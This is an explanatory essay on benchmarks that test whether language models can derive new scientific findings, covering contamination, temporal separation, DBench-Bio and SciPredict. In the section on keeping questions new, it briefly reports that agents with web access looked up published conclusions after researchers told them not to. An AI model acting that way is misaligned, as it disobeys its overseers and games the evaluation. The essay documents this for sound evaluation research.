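# Testing whether language models can derive new scientific knowledge

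## What counts as deriving new knowledge, and why recall tests miss it

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of text, at first to predict the next word. People now use these models to answer scientific questions, write code and work on research problems. Researchers usually measure their performance with a benchmark, a set of questions with agreed answers on which they can compare models. Most science benchmarks are recall tests, whose answers were already in print when developers trained the model. A discovery test is a newer kind of benchmark, designed so that the model must work out an answer it cannot have read. *A Survey of Scientific Large Language Models* (2025), which covers more than 190 benchmark datasets, describes a shift from fixed exams towards tests of the research process and of discovery.

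### How a recall test is built

MMLU-Pro, GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam are three well-known examples. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) built MMLU-Pro from an older collection of exam questions, MMLU, after removing 5,886 questions that most of a panel of eight small models could answer. They added problems from a website of worked science exercises and from two collections of theorem and college-exam problems. A language model then wrote extra wrong options until most questions had ten options, and experts checked the result. The benchmark has 12,032 questions in 14 disciplines.

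A question in this style might be, "A satellite moves from one circular orbit to another with four times the radius. By what factor does its orbital period grow?" The options would include 4, 8 and 16. The answer is 8, because the square of the period is proportional to the cube of the radius, and the square root of 4³ is 8.

GPQA ("Google-Proof Q&A") is much smaller and meant to be much harder. According to *AI Benchmarks and Datasets for LLM Evaluation* (2024), it has 448 multiple-choice questions written by specialists in biology, physics and chemistry, and skilled, well-resourced people from outside the field got only 34% of them right. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) has 2,500 questions from specialists around the world. The organisers rejected any question that leading models of the time could answer and put the rest through two rounds of review. Each question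 has a known, unambiguous answer that a quick web search does not turn up. The organisers also keep a private set of questions to check whether a model's score on the public ones is inflated.

These tests require reasoning as well as knowledge. Wang and colleagues examined 120 mistakes by GPT-4o, the strongest model they tested, and traced 39% to flawed reasoning, 35% to missing subject knowledge and 12% to calculation errors. The tests still count as recall tests because people already knew the answers and had made them public.

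Humanity's Last Exam is less clearly a recall test, because its questions are original and an original mathematics problem may well have an answer that nobody had published before. But whoever wrote the problem had to know the solution, and the organisers released the benchmark in January 2025, so it may be in the training text of any model trained later.

### Why a correct answer is ambiguous

A model's training cutoff is the date after which its developers added nothing to its training text. Whatever appeared before that date may be in the model. Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in that text, or in what the model can look up during the test. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, uses the word only for exposure during training. The wider sense is more useful for models with a search engine, because they can find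 an answer as easily as remember it. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Derive New Knowledge?*, therefore hold that search results should also date from before the model's release.

Suppose two models both answer 8 to the satellite question and so get the same score. One has the general law from its training text, substitutes 4, and takes the root. The other had this exact exercise in its training text, including the answer, and reproduces it. Asking for the working would not reliably show which model calculated the answer, because worked solutions circulate with the problems, as they did for the exercises that Wang and colleagues took from the web.

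An obvious remedy is to change the question. If the new radius is nine times the old one, the answer becomes 27, and a model that applies the law should find this as easy as the original. Kearns cites several studies in which paraphrasing a question, or changing the names in an arithmetic problem, changed scores drastically. This is a good reason not to take benchmark scores at face value, but it is weaker evidence of memorised answers than it looks. Kearns says the effect can occur even without contamination, since a model may simply be sensitive to wording.

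If the model does get 27, it has applied a law that has been in textbooks for centuries. That is more than repeating an exercise, but far from finding a law. At best, cleaning up a recall test produces a sound measure of how well a model uses what people already know, but the score doesn't show whether the model could add to that knowledge.

### Three senses of "new"

A discovery test needs answers that are new, and the word covers at least three different situations.

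A finding is new to the model if it is absent from the training text and from anything the model can look up. Human specialists may already know it, and the standard example is a result published a month after the training cutoff. A finding is new to the literature if nobody has published it, although somebody may know it. A statement can also be true even though nobody has yet observed that it is, such as a correct prediction about an experiment that no laboratory has run.

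Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, and his collaborator Neil Smalheiser had to draw part of this distinction long before language models existed. In *Undiscovered Public Knowledge* (1996), they set aside what individual people have in mind and counted as discovery only drawing out something that the public record implied but had never stated. They did this for the practical reason that anyone can search the printed record, but nobody can find out whether a thought has ever occurred to anyone. With a language model, there is at least a date after which it has had no access to new material, so newness to the model is the easiest of the three kinds to arrange. It is also the least demanding, since a result can be new to a model and already known to everyone else.

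In all three, findings also differ in whether they require a new measurement. Some follow from existing knowledge, and a good enough reasoner could reach them from a library. Mathematical theorems are the clearest example, and Yang and colleagues extend the idea to biology by defining derivation as combining established knowledge to infer something new. Other findings must be measured. For example, no amount of reading about an untested drug will reveal the percentage of patients it helps. Most results in the empirical sciences combine the two, with prior knowledge suggesting a direction and the experiment measuring the size of the effect or showing that the direction was wrong, so a model that fails to produce the measured part has not necessarily reasoned badly.

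### Fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome

Swanson's best-known result contains both parts. In Raynaud's syndrome, the small blood vessels of the fingers close up in the cold. In 1986 Swanson, working by hand from the titles of medical articles, brought together research on Raynaud's and research on fish oil. According to Thilakaratne, Falkner and Atapattu (2019), in *A systematic review on literature-based discovery workflow*, articles on Raynaud's reported that patients tend to have thick blood whose platelets clump easily. Articles on fish oil reported that one of its fatty acids reduces both thickness and clumping. The two groups of articles did not cite each other, and no later article had cited them together. Swanson concluded that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's.

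This pattern is known as the A-B-C model. One literature connects A (fish oil) with B (blood viscosity), another connects B with C (Raynaud's), and the inference is that A may affect C. This is uncertain because causal links do not chain together as reliably as steps in a proof. Fish oil could thin the blood by too little to help, or have another effect that cancels the benefit. Swanson and Smalheiser wrote that the purpose of joining the literatures was to draw attention to a link worth investigating, not to prove it.

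A clinical trial provided some evidence that fish oil helps patients with Raynaud's. In *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon*, DiGiacomo, Kremer and Shah (1989) randomly assigned 32 patients to take fish oil or olive oil capsules, then exposed their hands to cold. In the fish-oil group, the median time before an attack rose from 31.3 to 46.5 minutes after six weeks. Only patients with primary Raynaud's, the form that occurs without an underlying disease, benefited. Among these patients, cold no longer triggered an attack in five of the 11 who took fish oil, compared with one of the nine who took olive oil.

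Swanson (1989), in *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources of New Knowledge*, took an early report of the trial as support for his method. That seems fair, although the trial was small and its investigators gave their own physiological reason for running it, so they could have reached the idea without Swanson's help. That possibility doesn't weaken his claim, which was about what was in print. Derivation stopped at the idea that fish oil was worth trying, which followed from published articles. The extra 15 minutes and the lack of benefit in secondary Raynaud's had to be measured, because they do not follow from the fact that fish oil thins the blood and that these patients' blood is thick.

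The individual steps of the inference were easy, but choosing them was hard, because blood viscosity and every other feature of Raynaud's are connected with a great many things. In *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships*, a computer ranked everything linked only indirectly to Raynaud's. Fish oil came 1,025th by number of shared connections and 1,512th by a more refined statistical measure. Magnesium, which Swanson connected with migraine in 1988, did better but still came only 166th and 458th in the corresponding lists.

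Thilakaratne and colleagues distinguish open discovery, where the searcher starts from A alone, from closed discovery, where the searcher has both A and C and looks for what connects them. The test question "Could fish oil help patients with Raynaud's, and how?" poses a closed problem, because its writer has already chosen fish oil from a thousand or more candidates. A correct answer is much weaker evidence that a model can derive new knowledge than the same idea from a model given only the name of the disease.

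### Hiding everything after a date

The fish-oil question would have made an excellent discovery test in 1985, but it now tests recall because the link appears in many articles. Swanson's successors, who built programs to find A-B-C links automatically, soon found these programs hard to test. If a program finds a new link, nobody has confirmed it yet, so there is no known answer to mark it against.

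Their first solution was to give a program only the articles from before Swanson's discovery and see whether it suggested fish oil or magnesium. Yetisgen-Yildiz and Pratt (2008), in *Evaluation of Literature-Based Discovery Systems*, point out that there are only a handful of such discoveries, and that one hit doesn't show whether the hundreds of other suggestions on the program's list are any good. Worse, the developers know which answer they want and can adjust the program until it appears. This is also a kind of contamination, through the developer's memory. Even so, *Literature-based discovery*, a 2023 critique of evaluation in the field, describes this way of testing as still the most common.

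The better method keeps the idea of a date and drops the famous examples. Researchers choose a cutoff date, give the program only what appeared before it, and collect all its predictions. They then search the later literature for links that were absent before the cutoff, and use these as the answer key. Yetisgen-Yildiz and Pratt did this with a cutoff of 1 January 2004 and checked the predictions of their own program, LitLinker, against the next 21 months of articles. If T is the set of predicted links and G the set of links that really did appear later, two numbers sum up the outcome:

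precision = |T ∩ G| / |T|, recall = |T ∩ G| / |G|

Precision is the share of predictions that came true, and recall is the share of later findings that the program foresaw. (The word has nothing to do with recall tests in this formula.)

Preiss and Stevenson (2017), in *Quantifying and filtering knowledge generated by literature based discovery*, ran the procedure on the biomedical literature up to the end of 2005 and checked the predictions against the literature from 2006 to 2015. Their most successful setting predicted about 131 million pairs. Of these, 213,193 appeared in the following decade, giving a recall of 17.86% and a precision of 0.16%.

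A precision of 0.16% is nearly useless to a scientist who wants a short list of ideas, but it is a misleading measure of how many predictions were false. Preiss and Stevenson note that some of the unconfirmed pairs may be real links that nobody had found by 2015, and that others are too obvious for anyone to publish. Yetisgen-Yildiz and Pratt call measured precision a lower bound because of such undiscovered links. Precision can also overstate how many predictions are interesting, because a trivial link can still appear in a later article. The later literature records what people chose to study and publish, which only partly overlaps with what is true and interesting.

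With the programs of 2005, researchers could easily withhold later findings because they chose which articles to load. A language model's developers have already trained it, and an outside tester cannot reliably remove a paper from it. The tester therefore has to wait for new findings and use only those that became public after the developers trained or released the model. This method is called temporal separation, and it has to be repeated with newer findings for each new model.

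Using later papers is one of four ways to keep answers out of a model's reach. Researchers can also set problems that they have solved themselves and keep the solutions private, or set problems that nobody has solved. The fourth way is to alter the laws of nature in an invented world, or hide the laws that govern a simulated one, so that the model has to work them out from data.

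## Questions drawn from papers published after a model was trained

Temporal separation requires a steady supply of new questions. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 only a month after GPT-5.1, and no team of biologists could write several thousand questions in that time. Yang and colleagues therefore automated the work with DBench-Bio, a benchmark designed for monthly updates. It uses language models to turn newly published biology abstracts into questions.

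### From abstract to question

Yang and colleagues began with the Journal Citation Reports, which sorts journals into fields and ranks them by how often other articles cite them. A biologist picked 12 fields related to cell biology, including neurosciences, pathology, genetics and mathematical biology, and the team kept only the journals in the top quarter of each field. They collected abstracts from these journals and required each to postdate the release of the models under test. They dated each abstract by the day it was added to PubMed, the main public database of biomedical literature. This date is a better guide to when an abstract became public than the official publication date, because journals often put an article online weeks before the issue it belongs to.

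A language model then reads each abstract and writes one question and one reference answer, which is later used to grade the tested models' answers. The model is instructed to turn the main finding into a question about a cause or a mechanism, and to leave out numerical values. The instructions include an example about cancers with a mutated RAS gene, which depend on autophagy, the process by which cells digest and reuse their own parts. The question is "Is there any mechanistic difference between RAS-induced autophagy and physiological autophagy?" The answer is yes. In RAS-induced autophagy, the enzyme PI4KB replaces the one that normally starts the process.

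Leaving out numbers suits a test of derivation, since effect sizes have to be measured. The RAS example still depends heavily on measurement. A good reasoner might guess that a mutated gene changes how autophagy starts, but it is hard to see how anyone could have identified PI4KB without an experiment.

In the last step, a language model rates every pair from 1 to 5 on three qualities. Relevance is how well the pair fits its field, clarity is whether the question makes sense on its own, and centrality is whether the question concerns the abstract's main discovery. A pair must score at least 4 for relevance and 5 for clarity and centrality. Three biologists rated 200 pairs as a check, and their ratings agreed with the model's closely enough for Yang and colleagues to use it in place of human raters. The process produced 4,231 pairs for December 2025 and 3,791 for January 2026.

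None of these ratings measures whether the answer was new or whether a reader of the earlier literature could have worked it out. Yang and colleagues rely on the publication date to show that the answer was new, and they have no check on whether it could have been worked out.

Most of the sample questions also reveal part of the discovery. "How does melatonin exert anti-inflammatory effects on adult astrocytes?" presupposes that melatonin has these effects on astrocytes, a type of brain cell. Like the fish-oil question, this is a closed problem. The model has to find the particular connection that one laboratory reported, but it doesn't have to think of trying melatonin.

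### What the models scored

Yang and colleagues tested 11 models, including several from OpenAI's GPT-5 series, Google's Gemini 3 and the Chinese models DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi-K2 and GLM-4.7. A language model acting as judge compared each answer with the reference answer and scored it from 1 (completely wrong) to 5 (agrees on all the core facts). Yang and colleagues describe the averages as low for every model but published them only as charts, so later results can't be compared with the exact means.

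Many of the models can run in a "thinking" mode, in which they write out a long chain of reasoning before answering. This clearly helped Kimi-K2, GPT-5, GPT-5-Mini and GPT-5.2, but made almost no difference to DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-4.6 or GLM-4.7. If the questions mainly required inference from known facts, extra reasoning should have helped the models more evenly, although developers' thinking modes may also differ in quality.

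In the search experiments, Yang and colleagues gave GPT-5-Mini access to PubMed but cut off the results at the start of each edition. In the December edition, it could retrieve only literature from before 30 November 2025. Search alone brought little improvement. Yang and colleagues think this is because the articles it found mostly repeated what the model already knew.

Agents, which are language models that work in many steps with tools, did better. Yang and colleagues built two kinds. One alternates freely between reasoning and searching. The other assigns fixed roles to separate copies of the model, which plan the work, search, reason, write the answer and criticise it. Both beat plain GPT-5-Mini by about the same margin but lost to GPT-5.2 working without tools. Yang and colleagues suspected that this was because the agents' underlying model was weaker, so they repeated the comparison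 on 500 randomly chosen questions with different underlying models, including GPT-5.2. The agents again beat the models they were built on, and stronger models made stronger agents. The same restricted library was therefore of some use to a system that kept working on what it found.

Every model did worst in mathematical and computational biology. Yang and colleagues take this as a sign that the models struggle with complex mathematics and simulation. Another possible explanation is that many papers in this field introduce new algorithms or software, and a model can't use mathematical skill alone to work out how a program works if it was first described in the paper. The scores by field aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

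These results are also old for this field. The version of the paper presented in August 2026 still covers only the December and January editions, and the newest system in it is the thinking mode of Qwen3-Max, which Alibaba released on 26 January 2026. The paper has no scores for later systems, such as the GPT-6 models.

### Five kinds of failure

Yang and colleagues sort the wrong answers into five types and illustrate them with single cases rather than counts. They call the first a mechanism error, in which the model proposes several mechanisms, none of them correct. Their example is a question about brusatol, a compound from the seeds of a *Brucea* plant: "How does Brusatol (BRU) inhibit gastric cancer progression?"

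According to the reference answer, brusatol binds to the enzyme P4HA2 and speeds up its breakdown. The cancer cell then processes less sugar through glycolysis and makes less lactate. The enzyme HBO1 attaches a chemical tag made from lactate to histones, the proteins that DNA winds around. This tagging, called lactylation, makes nearby genes more active. With less lactate, the cell has fewer tags at two histone positions, H3K9 and H3K18, and the gene TTK, which the cell needs to divide, becomes less active.

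The model answered that brusatol probably blocks NRF2, a protein that protects cells from oxidative damage, and that it may weaken two growth-signalling pathways, PI3K/AKT and MAPK. It added that brusatol could halt cell division, hinder the tumour's spread and make it more sensitive to other treatments.

Much of the model's answer matches research on brusatol in other cancers. The first mechanism, NRF2 inhibition, is in the title of a 2019 review, *Brusatol, an NRF2 inhibitor for future cancer therapeutic*. A 2022 review, *Major Constituents From Brucea javanica and Their Pharmacological Actions*, reports that brusatol stops cell division and suppresses AKT signalling in a cancer of the nose and throat, and that it works well with the drug cisplatin in bowel cancer. *The mechanism of the PI3K-AKT-mTOR signaling pathway in renal cell carcinoma* reports that brusatol weakens PI3K/AKT signalling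 in kidney cancer cells and changes the proteins that mark their ability to spread. Some of these effects may well occur in stomach cancer too, since a drug can work in several ways at once, and the question didn't specify which mechanism to give.

A better reasoner could have come much closer to the reference answer, because several of its steps had already been published. *Brusatol inhibits HIF-1 signaling pathway and suppresses glucose uptake under hypoxic conditions* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2016) found that bowel cancer cells short of oxygen consumed less glucose when treated with brusatol, and that a gene for making lactate became less active. *Lactylation in health and disease*, a 2025 review, describes an experiment on stomach cancer in which reducing a glucose transporter also reduced lactylation at H3K9 and H3K18. The 2024 study *HBO1 catalyzes lysine lactylation and mediates histone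 H3K9la to regulate gene transcription* identified the enzyme that attaches the tags. *A rising star involved in tumour immunity*, a 2024 review, reports that lactylation at H3K18 increases the activity of TTK in pancreatic cancer, and that drugs against glycolysis reduce both lactylation and cell growth.

Together, these findings form a chain like the one Swanson built for fish oil. Brusatol lowers sugar use, lower sugar use means less lactylation, and less lactylation means less TTK. Each link comes from a different cancer or different conditions, so the chain would have been only a hypothesis, but it would have matched most of the reference answer except the first step, the binding to P4HA2. Lu and colleagues had instead traced the lower sugar use to a different protein, HIF-1α. A model could therefore have derived the middle and end of the mechanism, but the beginning probably had to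 come from a laboratory. The model would also have needed some reason to prefer this chain to the better-known effects of brusatol.

The second type, information omission, covers answers that leave out part of the reference answer. In the third, generic mechanism substitution, the model gives the textbook account of a molecule instead of the specific finding. Asked about melatonin and astrocytes, one model described melatonin's receptors, its antioxidant action and its effect on the inflammatory protein NF-kappaB. The model was partly right, since the reference answer also includes NF-kappaB and both mention a rise in the protective protein SIRT1. But it did not predict that melatonin would increase IL-6, a result that a textbook answer will miss because biologists more often associate this signalling molecule with causing inflammation.

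The fourth type is refusal. One model replied only that it had not yet learned how to answer the question. Yang and colleagues suggest that it either found no relevant knowledge or triggered a safety filter. If it triggered a filter, the score does not measure its ability in biology.

They call the last type overconfident reasoning, in which an agent answers from memory when it could have searched the literature. In their example, the agent is asked how SYB-1, a protein from the pipefish *Syngnathoides biaculeatus*, "enhances nonspecific immunity". The agent assumed that SYB-1 helps the fish fight microbes and worked out in some detail how it might do so. The reference answer is about the protein's effect on macrophages, a type of immune cell, and its promise as a food supplement. The agent should have searched, but its reading was reasonable because the question is ambiguous about whose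 immunity SYB-1 enhances. The question had still received full marks for clarity, which the benchmark requires of every question.

### Where the answers can leak

DBench-Bio breaks its own rule about release dates by including abstracts that were public before some of the tested models were released. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025, so any abstract that PubMed added in the first ten days of that month predates the model. Google released Gemini-3-Flash on 18 December, and Z.ai released GLM-4.7 on 23 December, so only about a week of the December edition came after GLM-4.7. The thinking mode of Qwen3-Max came out after the whole December edition and most of the January one.

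This probably did little harm. Developers usually stop adding training text some months before they release a model, so GPT-5.2 is unlikely to have read an abstract from early December. Yang and colleagues also found the same overall pattern in the January edition as in the December one, and all the January abstracts came after the release of GPT-5.2, Gemini-3-Flash and GLM-4.7. However, they don't list their models' training cutoffs, which would have been better evidence than release dates.

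Earlier versions of the same work are a more serious problem. Biologists often post a preprint, a draft that has not been peer reviewed, when they submit a paper to a journal. Review commonly takes months, so a finding that entered PubMed in December 2025 may have been on a preprint server that spring, well before a model's training cutoff. Authors also present results at conferences, and the abstracts go online. PubMed's entry date for the journal article doesn't show whether the finding appeared earlier, and the DBench-Bio pipeline has no step that looks for earlier versions.

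For *BioStudyBench*, a newer benchmark of biomedical data analysis, Li, Karim and Gensbigler (2026) dated each paper by its first appearance, whether on a preprint server, on a journal's website or in print, and dropped 95 candidates that had earlier preprints. Automatic matching can miss earlier versions. *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (2026) started from about 25,000 papers and removed those that resembled earlier preprints on arXiv, a server used mostly by physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists. A manual check of 200 of the remaining papers found one with an older public version. For biology, a check against arXiv alone would miss many more, because biologists mostly use other servers.

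Search tools can also expose a model to papers published after the cutoff. Li and colleagues found that literature databases sometimes enter 1 January when only the year of a paper is available. A study from December 2026 could then be dated 1 January 2026 and pass a filter meant to exclude everything after June. Their tools therefore check every date a second time. They also remove links to later papers that cite an article, block the target paper by its identifiers and switch off general web search. In 17,429 tool calls, none of the 8,071 records returned had a date after the cutoff. By comparison, Yang and colleagues describe only a date limit on PubMed.

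Nobody outside the company that developed a model can fully check what text it was trained on. The developer's stated cutoff date doesn't show which documents were used, and Li and colleagues note that it may not cover the later stages of training, when developers refine a model's behaviour with additional data. They also cite studies in which models told to ignore what they had learned after a certain date went on using it.

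Researchers can ask a model what it remembers. For *IdeaScientist* (2026), a system that generates research ideas, the researchers gave each of five models the titles of ten recent papers and found no obvious sign that the models knew them. They used titles alone because an abstract would have given away the content. They accept that a model could still have learned a finding from a talk, a press release or a paraphrase without recognising the paper's title.

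A better approach is to compare a model's performance on material from before and after its training cutoff. *Rethinking Multimodal Time-Series Forecasting Evaluation* (2026) did this with forecasts of how often people search for various terms online. Two language models, Gemini-2.0-Flash and DeepSeek-V3, made errors about 15% and 12% larger for the period after their June 2024 cutoff. The errors of two specialised forecasting models, whose training data could not have contained the answers for either period, changed by less than 2%. The later period was therefore not much harder to forecast, and the language models probably did better on the earlier one because their training data covered it.

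*InquiTree* (2026) made a similar comparison using multi-step research tasks built from 30 scientific papers. Every model except DeepSeek-R1 did worse on papers from after its cutoff. The sample is small and the later papers may have been harder, but the result is consistent with models benefiting from having seen the earlier ones. The DBench-Bio pipeline could run the same comparison at a much larger scale, since it can produce an edition for any past month. If a model scored no better on abstracts from well before its cutoff than on later ones, then remembering papers would help little on this kind of question, and small leaks would hardly matter.

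Leaks would normally raise scores, so they can't explain the low averages on DBench-Bio, but they could distort the ranking. A model with a later cutoff is more likely to have been trained on preprints of the papers in the test, which may account for some of its lead over an older model.

### New papers with familiar answers

Even when a paper is known to postdate a model's training, a question drawn from it may be answerable from older knowledge. One of Yang and colleagues' sample questions asks how cancers evade the immune system. Long before December 2025, textbooks explained that tumours can display proteins that switch off attacking immune cells, hide the fragments that would mark them as abnormal, or attract other cells that dampen the immune response. A model can answer much of this question from memory, so the question mostly tests recall.

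The way Yang and colleagues select papers makes such questions likely. They do not exclude review articles, which summarise earlier research, and journals that specialise in reviews tend to rank near the top of their fields because scientists cite reviews heavily. Li and colleagues, by contrast, removed reviews, editorials and case reports at the start. Yang and colleagues' clarity rating may also contribute, because a question has to make sense without its abstract, and the easiest way to achieve that is to drop the details that tied it to one study.

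Original studies can be predictable too. Li and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol only a neutrally worded question about each of 2,131 papers that analysed existing data and first appeared between July and September 2026. The model labelled 85% of the findings as unknown to it. Where a paper had found an effect, the model correctly predicted its direction and statistical significance 83% of the time, and 81% of the time for findings it had labelled unknown. If leaked papers were responsible for this accuracy, one might expect it to fall from July to September, but it barely changed.

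Part of this success comes from the model's tendency to predict that a study found an effect. When a study had found none, the model was right in only 16% of cases. Many of the papers also reuse the same few public datasets, such as the American health survey NHANES. A new paper on one of these datasets often resembles the many already published on it.

DBench-Bio reports low scores on new findings and this experiment reports high ones, but they test different things. In this experiment, the model predicts whether one thing raises or lowers another, which is often easy to guess from general knowledge. A typical DBench-Bio question already reveals that, and the model has to give the mechanism, naming specific enzymes and genes. There are many plausible candidates, and the reference answer contains only a few of them.

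Li and colleagues dealt with predictability in two ways. They gave low priority to findings that GPT-6 Sol had predicted, which is one reason their final benchmark has only 25 tasks. They also ran every task twice, once with the model answering only from what it had learned in training and once with it working as an agent that could search the older literature, download the public data behind the study and analyse it. An answer passed if it fell within the paper's margin of error or, for findings without a number, if it matched the direction and significance.

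| Model | Passed from prior knowledge | Passed with data and tools |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 50.7% | 94.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 40.0% | 94.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46.7% | 93.3% |
| GLM 5.3 | 26.7% | 81.3% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 24.0% | 56.0% |

The first column of scores is needed to interpret the second, because GPT-6 Astra passed half the tasks with no data, even after the screening. Data and tools added an average of 47 percentage points across all eight models that Li and colleagues tested. Memory is a poor explanation for this difference because a memorised answer would help in both runs, although a leak through the search tools would help only in the second. The high scores also show how much access to evidence matters. These agents could calculate the result from the same kind of data the original researchers had, whereas a model answering the brusatol question had no experiment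 to analyse.

### Keeping the questions new

A set of questions expires at different times for different models, depending on their knowledge cutoffs. Li and colleagues list developers' published cutoffs for eight models from 2026, and one can compare these with the two editions of DBench-Bio.

| Model | Stated cutoff | December 2025 questions | January 2026 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | June 2026 | too old | too old |
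| GPT-6 Luna | 18 May 2026 | too old | too old |
| GPT-6 Astra | 30 April 2026 | too old | too old |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | March 2026 | too old | too old |
| GLM 5.3 | January 2026 | too old | doubtful |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | December 2025 | doubtful | still new |
| MiMo V2.6 Pro | November 2025 | still new | still new |
| Qwen3.8 27B | September 2025 | still new | still new |

Within a year, the published version of DBench-Bio has become a recall test for the four models at the top of the list, which include the strongest. Under Yang and colleagues' stricter rule, which counts from a model's release, it is no longer a valid test for any of the eight. Li and colleagues expect the same to happen to their own tasks once training cutoffs pass September 2026. Both methods can still produce new questions, but someone has to keep running them.

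Renewing the questions also makes scores harder to compare. If a model released in June does better on the June questions than an older model did on the January ones, the newer model may be better or the June questions may be easier. Testing both models on the June questions solves this, as long as the older one is still available. Princeton University's *SciConBench*, which tests whether agents can reach the conclusions of medical evidence reviews, adds questions every month and reports results on both the new questions and a fixed core set. The core set allows comparisons over time, but newer models may have seen its answers in training, which could explain why a model improves on the core set but not on the new questions.

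SciConBench also blocks access to the published reviews while an agent is working. Li and colleagues, citing the SciConBench paper, report that this is necessary because agents with open web access looked up the published conclusion even after the researchers told them not to. With the block in place, the best agent in the original study reached an F1 score of 0.337 out of a possible 1. F1 combines precision (the share of an agent's statements that were correct) and recall (the share of the review's conclusions that the agent covered).

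## Predicting the results of experiments

Another way to use new papers is to give the model a full description of an experiment without the result and ask it what the researchers found.

*SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau et al., 2026) contains 405 tasks in which a model predicts the result of an experiment. One task compares white-faced capuchins with another species of capuchin monkey. Researchers spread pieces of apple over a small area and counted how many monkeys fed there together, as a measure of social tolerance. They also gave the monkeys three puzzle boxes with food inside. The model has to choose between four outcomes: the species are alike, white-faced capuchins score higher on both measures, they score lower on both, or they are more tolerant but worse at the puzzles. The study found that they scored lower on both.

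### The SciPredict tasks

The tasks cover 33 subfields, with half of them in biology and a quarter each in physics and chemistry. Specialists wrote the tasks from experimental papers published after 31 March 2025. Reviewers rejected any paper whose first version had appeared online by that date. DBench-Bio has no such check for preprints. The work took 7,380 hours of experts' time and cost $336,000, so monthly updates are unlikely.

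About 40% of the tasks are multiple choice, with three or four options. About 32% are free-form, and a judge model marks an answer correct only if it meets every condition in a rubric. One task about fear in mice has seven conditions, the last of which requires the model to predict that silencing certain nerve endings makes no reliable difference. The remaining 28% of tasks ask for a number, which must fall within a range the specialists set.

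Sehwag and colleagues tested 15 models with web search switched off. A separate group of experts, about three-quarters of whom had doctorates, answered the same questions to provide a human baseline.

| | Multiple choice | Free-form | Numerical | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 36.2% | 22.4% | 12.8% | 25.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 33.5% | 17.8% | 14.0% | 23.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 28.8% | 17.3% | 12.5% | 20.6% |
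| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.8% | 10.9% | 8.6% | 14.7% |
| Human experts | 26.5% | 22.1% | 8.9% | 20.2% |

Gemini 3 Pro scored highest of the 15 models and Llama 3.1 8B lowest. The experts' multiple-choice score was about the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

Each format has its own tasks, so differences between the columns may reflect the tasks as well as the format. Sehwag and colleagues therefore rewrote the multiple-choice tasks as free-form questions about the same experiments. Accuracy fell for nearly all the models, so part of their multiple-choice score came from the right answer being listed among the options.

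Gemini 3 Pro's lead over the experts comes almost entirely from chemistry, where it scored 26% and they scored 9%. The two were level in physics and within about a point of each other in biology. Models may simply have learned more chemistry, but the choice of experts may also have contributed to the gap. Sehwag and colleagues say they matched tasks to people's specialisms, yet they list zoology as a match for laser physics and educational technology as a match for catalysis. Better-matched specialists might well have scored higher than 20%.

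### The predictability ceiling

Even the right specialist could not have answered every question. One task is to predict how much the output of a lithium niobate light modulator drifts in 16 minutes, and any answer from 7.2 to 8.8 decibels counts as correct. A physicist may know that such devices drift, but the amount depends on how this one was made. The predictability ceiling is the best score anyone could reach from the information given, without running the experiment.

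The ceiling also depends on how precise an answer has to be. The modulator task allows an error of 10% either way. Another numerical task, on the response time of a light-sensitive electrode, accepts any answer from 0.0002 to 0.0042 seconds, a twentyfold range.

Nobody can calculate the ceiling for such a mixed set of experiments, but the experts gave some idea of it by rating each task from 1 to 5 for how feasible it was to answer without doing the experiment.

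| Experts' feasibility rating | Number of tasks | Experts' accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (impossible without the experiment) | 65 | 3% |
| 2 | 135 | 6% |
| 3 | 49 | 12% |
| 4 | 107 | 27% |
| 5 (very feasible) | 49 | 76% |

Sehwag and colleagues summarise this as a rise from about 5% to about 80%. The models also did better on tasks that the experts had rated more feasible, so the ratings reflect something about the tasks themselves, not just which ones suited a particular expert.

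A task can be feasible mainly because researchers have already measured nearly the same thing, even if it can't be solved from theory. One task with the top feasibility rating asked the expert to predict a statistic describing how the number of protons varies between collisions of gold nuclei. The expert answered 0.4, at the upper end of the accepted range of 0.25 to 0.40, and cited an earlier run of the same experiment that had found about 0.4.

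That answer also suggests that the experts may have been able to search for information, which the models were not allowed to do. The expert cited particular figures in earlier papers, and Sehwag and colleagues don't mention barring the experts from searching. An expert who came across the source paper would have got the answer right and might have rated the task as very feasible. This could account for some of the 76%, though not for the models' better scores on the same tasks.

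Experts also did surprisingly badly on the 200 tasks rated 1 or 2, getting only 10 right. The average rating for each format implies that dozens of these tasks must have been multiple choice, and guessing on those alone should have produced about ten correct answers. Reviewers had insisted on plausible wrong options, and the experts may have been drawn to them. If so, the low-rated tasks include some results that contradicted what specialists expected, as well as results that nobody could have foreseen.

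### Knowing which predictions to trust

A forecaster is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often its forecasts come true. Calibration matters in a laboratory because a model that is right only a quarter of the time could still be useful to a scientist if its stated confidence showed which predictions were likely to be right.

Sehwag and colleagues asked the models to rate the same things as the experts and found that the models' accuracy was about 20% regardless of the ratings they gave. Qwen 3 235B gave the top feasibility rating to about three-quarters of the tasks and got 17% of those right.

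Some models look slightly better in the detailed scores. GPT-5.2 was right on 9% of the tasks it rated 2 for feasibility and 23% of those it rated 4. The experts also rated their confidence in each answer, but these ratings were much less informative than their feasibility ratings, with accuracy rising only from 12% at the lowest level to 30% at the highest. GPT-5.2's confidence ratings did about as well, with 8% correct at level 2 and 24% at level 4. The experts' advantage was mainly in recognising which questions could be answered.

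### Supplying the relevant facts

In a second round, Sehwag and colleagues added a short list of background facts, which specialists had compiled largely from earlier studies. This raised the models' accuracy by about 3 percentage points on average and the experts' by less than one. In the capuchin task, the correct option follows almost directly from the listed facts that brown capuchins use tools and tolerate others close by while doing so, and that white-faced capuchins are less known for using tools.

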